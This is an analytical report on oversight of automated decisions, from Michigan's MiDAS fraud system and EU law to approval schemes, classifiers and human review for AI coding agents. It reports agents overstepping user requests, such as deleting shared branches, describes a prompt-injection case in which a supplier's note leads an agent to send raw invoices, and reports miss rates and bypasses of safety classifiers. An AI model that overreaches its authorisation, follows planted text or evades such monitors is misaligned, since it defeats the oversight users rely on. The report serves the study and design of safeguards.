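Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the state's full review of 49,910 people. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone and nobody appealed, and 44% of another 22,589 that MiDAS had started and then referred to an investigator. The better-known 93% error rate, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not owed but had not intended to cheat. The 85% reversal rate therefore overstates how often MiDAS was wrong about overpayments, but MiDAS was very bad at judging intent, which was the basis for the penalty.

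The state refunded $20.8 million after the review. A class action then led to a $20 million settlement, which a court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The agency estimated that about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, but the settlement covered only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The attorney general said the money "cannot undo the hardships these residents faced".

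The state won an important part of the litigation. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that two of the agency's supervisors could not be held personally liable to the four claimants still suing them. The court found that the agency had sent each claimant notices and offered an appeal before taking anything, but it did not decide whether the notices were constitutionally adequate. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the four, had admitted deleting emails from the agency and leaving its online letters unread. Supporters of prior approval would answer that a safeguard for tens of thousands of people should not depend on each of them reading messages about benefits that ended long ago.

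### What European law requires

European law often permits action followed by review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, all of which can happen after the decision takes effect.

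Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a human signs off on a decision. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

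Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to spot anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. An act-first design can meet all these requirements if somebody is watching and can step in.

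The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

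Article 14 is not yet binding. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

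*Article 14 at runtime*, one reader's post on a European Commission discussion forum, interprets Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring oversight of each action an agent takes, with the system permitting the action, refusing it or sending it to a person. Article 14 itself requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and it requires approval beforehand only for biometric matches.

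A European system like MiDAS could avoid the restrictions in both laws. The AI Act counts systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people, which fairly describes MiDAS. The GDPR has no such exclusion, though a government could still authorise the system by law if it provided suitable safeguards.

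### Approval at scale

The best objection to approval is that it delays every good action to stop a few bad ones, and may stop hardly any when there are many requests. A reviewer who gets hundreds of requests a day may approve them without reading them. Actions are then still delayed, and the reviewer can be blamed for the bad ones, even though nobody really checked them.

Avoiding delay was a weak reason to skip human approval in Michigan. The state's figures imply about 68,000 fraud findings in 22 months, or roughly 3,100 a month. At an hour each, about 20 full-time examiners could have reviewed them all. Later refunds came to about $300 per finding, so reviews at $60 an hour would have covered their cost by preventing a fifth of the wrongful collection. This calculation leaves out the hardship people suffered and the fact that they eventually got the money back. Waiting a few weeks to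 decide would have done little harm, since the disputed payments had usually already been made.

Approval could still be nominal, however, because staff who made fraud findings had to apply the same rules as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud. They could add little judgement, which may be one reason why reviewers still reversed 44% of the cases that had gone to an investigator. The gap between 44% and 85% does not reliably measure what the investigators contributed, because the cases sent to them may have differed from the rest.

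CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Under its plan, however, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer, which would have encouraged those short of time to agree. Approval is a real check only if refusing is as easy as agreeing and the reviewer has evidence beyond the computer's own conclusion.

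Supporters of approval reply that only a few consequential decisions should require it. MiDAS could have kept comparing records and sending questionnaires automatically, while an examiner decided whether there had been fraud and whether to start taking money. Michigan later moved in this direction by prohibiting fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

People can also approve a rule before it is applied to thousands of cases, by checking a sample of its results. If the early findings resembled the later ones, an examiner who properly investigated the first 20 that the computer made alone would have expected to find about 17 of them wrong. That would have been enough to halt the launch, and the check would have taken a few days' work. Checking a sample works for errors that a faulty rule repeats, but much less well for rare ones.

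Reserving approval in this way requires someone to identify the consequential decisions in advance, and some of them look routine. In Michigan, sending a claimant a questionnaire started a countdown to a fraud finding, whether or not the claimant had seen the questions.

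## The case for an automated check, with people called only for exceptions

Supporters of the third position think most actions are too harmless to justify a person's time, but a few do irreparable damage. They would have software check every action before it takes effect and call a person only when the check is inconclusive.

The bank's account locks show why the person still matters. By the earlier figures, an analyst's approval cost $30.50 per proposed lock and was worth $1.80. Suppose the bank instead runs a three-second check that flags half of the wrong locks and 0.4% of the correct ones.

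| Compared with acting first | Harm prevented per lock | Cost per lock |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst approves every lock | $1.80 | $30.50 |
| Check refuses every lock it flags | $1.50 | $5.84 |
| Check refers flagged locks to the analyst | $0.90 | $0.31 |

If the check can block a lock on its own, each false alarm leaves a thief in an account and costs $1,500, so even a 0.4% false-alarm rate is too high. If it refers flagged locks to the analyst instead, a false alarm delays the lock by ten minutes and costs $2 of the analyst's time. The analyst approves some of the wrong locks, but reviews only about 3% of all locks. Of the three designs, only referral to the analyst improves on acting first.

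### Sorting actions by impact

The simplest check is a list that sorts actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. AWS calls these tiers autonomous, notify and approve. The bank might let its agent hold a transfer to a new payee without telling anyone, notify an analyst of each account lock, and require approval to close an account. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that every request must pass through, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent.

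For the approve tier, AWS recommends that each request show the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasons, the likely impact and what the agent has done so far. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. Somebody has to decide which default is safe, though. Refusing is safe when the request is to delete old records, but refusing to act on an account that a thief is emptying could do more harm than acting.

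*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar scheme for agents that run scientific computing jobs. In its middle setting, agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. They need the user's confirmation for every job they submit and for changes anywhere else, partly because such changes could alter the agents' own permissions. Even a small, reversible change belongs in the top tier if it would loosen the checks on later actions.

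Tiers are easy to apply and predictable, but they sort actions by kind, and the same action can be acceptable in one case and forbidden in another. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue while it holds delegated authority, but not after someone has revoked it. Judging such cases requires a check that considers the circumstances.

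### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its original default was to ask the user before each change or command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a mode that replaces most of those requests with an automated decision:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. Users can add narrow rules of their own, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
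2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers normally keep past versions and can review or reverse the edits later.
3. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which at launch was another Claude model. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and either clears the action or blocks it.

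The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as irreversible destruction, sending data outside the organisation and weakening security. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

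After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the decision. After a false alarm, then, the agent usually only has to try once more. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands over to the user. If the agent is running unattended and can't ask anyone, auto mode ends the session instead.

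The handover rule calls a person when the agent keeps running into blocks, not when the classifier is unsure. If the classifier narrowly allows a doubtful action, the action goes ahead and nobody is notified. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a program closer to the bank's third design, built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. The engineer dropped the program when Anthropic released auto mode, which interrupts people much less often but also gives them fewer chances to settle a doubtful case.

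### Why fewer false alarms meant more misses

Anthropic measured the classifier on real actions from its own employees' sessions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overreaching actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

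The reasoning stage examines only what the filter has flagged, so it can clear blocks but not add them. Clearing a mistaken block lowers the false alarm rate, but clearing a correct one raises the miss rate. On these figures, the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms and about 11% of its correct blocks.

If one action in 1,000 were bad, the reasoning stage would be worth having as long as a miss did less than about 780 times the harm of a false alarm. If a false alarm cost ten cents, the limit would be $78 per miss. Many coding mistakes cost less than that to fix, but deleting a company's live database costs far more.

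The 17% is also uncertain. It is about nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's engineers used the same 52 actions to tune the filter, so the classifier could do worse on new ones. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed.

### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

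OpenAI released a comparable system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex runs inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but cannot reach the network. Auto-review comes into play when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

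- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713.
- The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction in interruptions at roughly 200-fold, which measures convenience but does not show how many of the 713 approvals were wrong. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This figure cannot be used to rank it against auto mode, with its 83%, because Anthropic used real actions.

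OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar limit on repeated attempts, which stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, though the reviewer may refuse it again. If an agent triggers too many routine reviews, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox's boundary rather than making the reviewer more lenient. The sandbox limits what an agent can reach even when the reviewer is wrong, but harm that the agent does inside it goes unreviewed.

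### From option to default

Automated checks soon became normal. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode from 14 August. An update on 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

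Anthropic justified the August change partly with a trial in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, which weakens the comparison, as does the use of an AI model to grade the harm.

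Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the withheld attacks is better evidence because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it was given. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes the work as a pilot, and Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

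### The maker grades its own check

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the agents, design the checks and publish most of the results, and both gain when customers let agents run for longer. Hiring outside testers helps, but the company still chooses what they test. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file is meant to take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so the result reflects the models more than auto mode's classifier. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode later that August, though in only a handful of runs.

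Independent researchers have obtained much worse results on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were easy to misread, such as cancelling "my stale job" when jobs with similar names belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond the request, and auto mode stopped 27, a miss rate of 81%. Of the 142 actions, 51 were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The classifier examined the other 91 and allowed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 acceptable actions it examined.

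Ji and colleagues caution that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one model on invented tasks in April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's project. The study still shows how much a miss rate depends on the cases chosen. A company deciding whether to rely on an automated check needs the miss rate for its own kind of work, which neither Anthropic's figure nor those in the study provide.

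Counting blocked actions can also mislead. Jing and colleagues found that one small model, when asked for a structured answer, let through none of 80 forbidden requests but correctly denied only 22. The other 58 were blocked because the software could not read the model's answers, and the same fault blocked most of the legitimate requests.

### Blind spots that agent and checker share

An automated check adds least when it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1% of its actions and a checker misses 10% of those oversteps. If their mistakes are independent, the checker allows an overstep in one of every 1,000 actions. If the checker makes the same mistake as the agent in half of the oversteps, that rises to at least one in 200. Auto mode has this weakness because one Claude model checks another, and similar training may lead both to read a vague instruction the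 same way.

Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. Its engineers found that including the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing this material stops the agent's reasoning from influencing the classifier, but it can't remove habits that both models learned in training. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review would not protect against a model that deliberately concealed its aims.

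An agent and its checker can also miss the same danger because both lack the same information. A command to clear temporary files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on instructions stored elsewhere in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a design called Caper, which runs each command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the working environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed and whether the command read any passwords. A separate model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

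Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper and changed nothing else. Harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on a general set of risky coding tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the test concerns auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product. Using a model to predict a command's effects instead of observing them prevented about as much harm, but it blocked 62% of harmless commands, compared with 1% for observation.

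This supports GoEx's claim that results are easier to judge than code, and Caper checks the results while it can still discard them. The method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so a trial run can't show what will happen after an email reaches its recipient. A program could also behave differently when it runs again.

Adding a second checker from another company may reduce shared blind spots, but it can also block many legitimate requests. Jing and colleagues gave models 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. The best model made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. When they required a second model to agree, it caught the wrong approval but refused 171 legitimate requests. Those refusals would either stop useful work or go to a person, which brings back the workload that the automated check was supposed to remove.

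### When consent is unclear

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't clearly cover it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

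Current models can apply explicit permissions. The best model in Jing and colleagues' study was right on 99.1% of the requests with formal rules, and on all 160 test cases that stated in ordinary language who had authorised what. Vague requests are harder because the permission may not exist in a form a checker could find. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that an automated judge may treat background information as permission where a person would read it more narrowly.

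Unclear consent is one of the best reasons to call a person because the programmer, like LookOut's users, knows the answer, such as whether "clean up" included the shared branches. In auto mode, the agent sometimes asks for permission after a block, but not when the classifier has mistaken a vague request for consent. Organisations can reduce the ambiguity by writing rules in advance. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletion commands, and Anthropic has added a class of actions, including sending secrets outside the organisation, that the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them.

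### Changes that people still review by hand

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. In March, Anthropic also said that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default, it again recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

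Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he changes live infrastructure. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set the classifier not to approve messages to other people, and Nuro's engineer checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are poor evidence of how well it works, but they show that satisfied users keep human approval for actions that affect someone else or where a mistake would be serious.

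Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. It is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks or approve requests without reading them.

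## Whether people catch bad actions when asked to approve them

The case for approval depends on B, the share of bad actions that a reviewer stops, which is set at 60% in the worked examples. Measured values range from about 5% to 76%, in studies with very different reviewers, screens and bad actions.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the largest study before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different.

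Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table come from subtracting these reported numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. A person who saw only the classifier's doubtful cases would have far fewer requests to read and might do better.

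Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could account for part of the decline.

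Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to replace manual approval with its own classifier. The testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs. The study also used only one type of planted event, an obviously dangerous command, which suits a classifier with written rules against such commands. The classifier did much worse on the ambiguous requests in Ji and colleagues' study, where a programmer who knew which job was "stale" might have caught many of the oversteps. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates for the tester study. Still, to match the classifier on these commands, programmers guarding their own code would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

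### Why users reject more plans than commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were bad. To measure how often people catch bad actions, researchers need to know which requests were bad.

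Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and it arrives before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easy. People may therefore review better when they review a whole task at once.

The comparison doesn't prove this, though. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught a harmful action. A plan also contains more to object to. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans without reading any more carefully. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent later departs from it.

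A middle course is to ask for approval at selected points during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a model that chooses those points by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster this way than when they confirmed only at the end, and 81% preferred it. These results don't show whether people caught more errors.

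Many actions never reach a reviewer, and B is zero for those actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or set the program to run commands without approval.

### Whether approving turns into monitoring

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of users who stop approving each action. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also stopped the agent while it was working more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it next stops. Anthropic concludes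 that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

The reasons for interrupting support this only in part. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If experienced users had the same mix of reasons, they stopped the agent to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* uses the same data but emphasizes that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

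Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Selection could also matter, because the heaviest users may have worked differently from the start. The sample covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day.

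Some independent evidence supports the idea that approval is only one kind of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Interviews can show that people do these things, but not how many errors they catch. Anthropic's study doesn't show this either, because it counted interruptions, not bad actions.

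Even if Anthropic's reading is right, monitoring does not raise B. Users interrupt after the agent has started acting, so any harm they prevent counts toward D, the averted share. The value of monitoring therefore depends on whether users can stop or undo what the agent has started.

### Habituation over months

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated event. Research on security warnings documented it before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few Android users read or understood the permissions an app requested. Böhme and Köpsell's 2010 field experiment found that people tend to accept consent requests that look like familiar boilerplate. But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings found that a warning's effectiveness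 depended strongly on its design.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public projects. They split each person's reviews, 11,429 in all, at the midpoint. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall.

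The reviewers may still have been right to approve more. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and all the main agents received updates during the period. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. Also, 28% of the reviewers became less approving. The study makes it plausible that B fell, but it did not measure B.

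### What the approval screen shows

Reviewers also miss bad actions because the request doesn't contain the evidence they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These reports can't be used to estimate B, because nobody reports the damage that a refusal prevented.

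Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen affects whether people catch bad actions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks the user to approve sending that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

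They divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them bad.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests stopped | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
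| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step only reorganised that information and may have had no effect on whether people caught bad requests. After adjustment, the 95% interval for the change in unsafe approvals ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 bad requests whether or not the screen stated the consequence.

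At $60 an hour, the extra 17 seconds between the first screen and the last cost about 28 cents per request. The reviewer also refuses about six more good requests in every hundred. The added time and refusals are justified when a bad action could delete a customer's records, but hard to justify for routine edits that the user can reverse.

### Confident reviewers who miss the error

A clearer screen can also make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how to display a web-browsing agent's work. The final design spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to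 draw conclusions from with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers use an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the available checks. The instructions warned them that those checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of these faults and advanced programmers 57%, but frequent use of AI agents made no detectable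 difference.

Participants in this study reviewed finished code rather than single actions, and no group worked without an agent, so some of the misses may reflect the ordinary difficulty of reading code. In another experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Adding a human reviewer who can overrule a good automated check can therefore lower accuracy.

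### How the number of requests, time and stakes change B

The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that the number of approval requests matters most clearly over long sessions. It may not matter over short ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group had to decide on only ten actions, because a model had already approved the other eight, and blocked 53.9%. Both groups spent about two minutes or a little more on their decisions, which is probably too little time for fatigue to build up.

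The share of requests that are bad may matter as much as their number. Half of the requests were bad in Hossain and colleagues' experiment and over a third in Yan's, and people stopped between 33% and 76% of the bad ones they were asked about. The 33% comes from a third group in Yan's experiment, who had first written their own rules for when the assistant should ask. Anthropic's testers each met one bad request among possibly dozens of harmless ones, and they stopped 13.6% of the bad requests. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but if rarity does make bad requests harder to catch, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves.

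People also tend to take longer when they catch bad actions. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action when they approved all of them. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the longer figure includes time spent fixing the code. None of these researchers randomly assigned time limits, so it isn't clear how much a few more seconds alone would help. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the best screen took 33 seconds per request, less than the plain log. At that rate, one person would need more than six and a half hours to read the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot.

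The evidence on stakes is thinner, because none of these experiments put the reviewers' own money or data at risk. In interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. When Yan's participants were asked to approve every action, they blocked 79% of the assistant's attempts to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of its unrequested calls to confirm a flight. Excluding that harmless call, they blocked 68% of the overreach. People seem to guard more closely against consequences they recognise. At work, though, pressure often leads people to check less carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

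Reviewing the bank's deletions of old records is worthwhile if it stops at least 4% of the bad ones, so a catch rate of 5% would be just enough. The bank should therefore measure B for its own reviewers by planting harmless fake requests among the real ones. If reviewers stopped 20 of 100 fakes, their true catch rate would probably be between 13% and 29%.

Telling reviewers what they missed might also make them more careful. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed their programmers the results of the first three tasks, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the gain. The effect of seeing an error may not last long. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure.

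## Whether an action can be undone after the alert

Repair matters more if reviewers let through many of the bad actions that reach them, and it matters even more in an act-first design. D, the averted share, can't exceed what people can still repair, however quickly an alert arrives.

Actions fall into four groups by how far repair can go:

- **Reversible.** The bank's agent rewrites an internal note, and staff can bring back the old text at any time.
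- **Reversible for a limited time.** The agent deletes a customer's documents, and the storage system keeps a copy for 30 days.
- **Compensable.** The agent charges a fee by mistake. The bank refunds it, though the customer has gone without the money for a week.
- **Irreversible.** The agent emails one customer's statement to another, who reads it.

### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) gives a more detailed version. Its five classes let software look up how recoverable an action is before the agent takes it. The table adds examples from the bank.

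| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act | Reading a balance |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Charging a fee |
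| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes all changes to access | Ask each time | Locking an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Emailing a statement |

There is no separate class for actions that can be undone only within a time limit, but a tool's entry can state the limit. R1 applies only if a record holds the full earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

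Under the default policy, an analyst would approve every account lock. In the accounting model, this was far more expensive than acting first. The policy and the model lead to different choices because the classes describe only recovery and leave out the harm done by waiting. Waghmare and Sufi warn against using the classes in place of a judgement of severity. The classes help a designer estimate D, but choosing a design requires the other quantities too.

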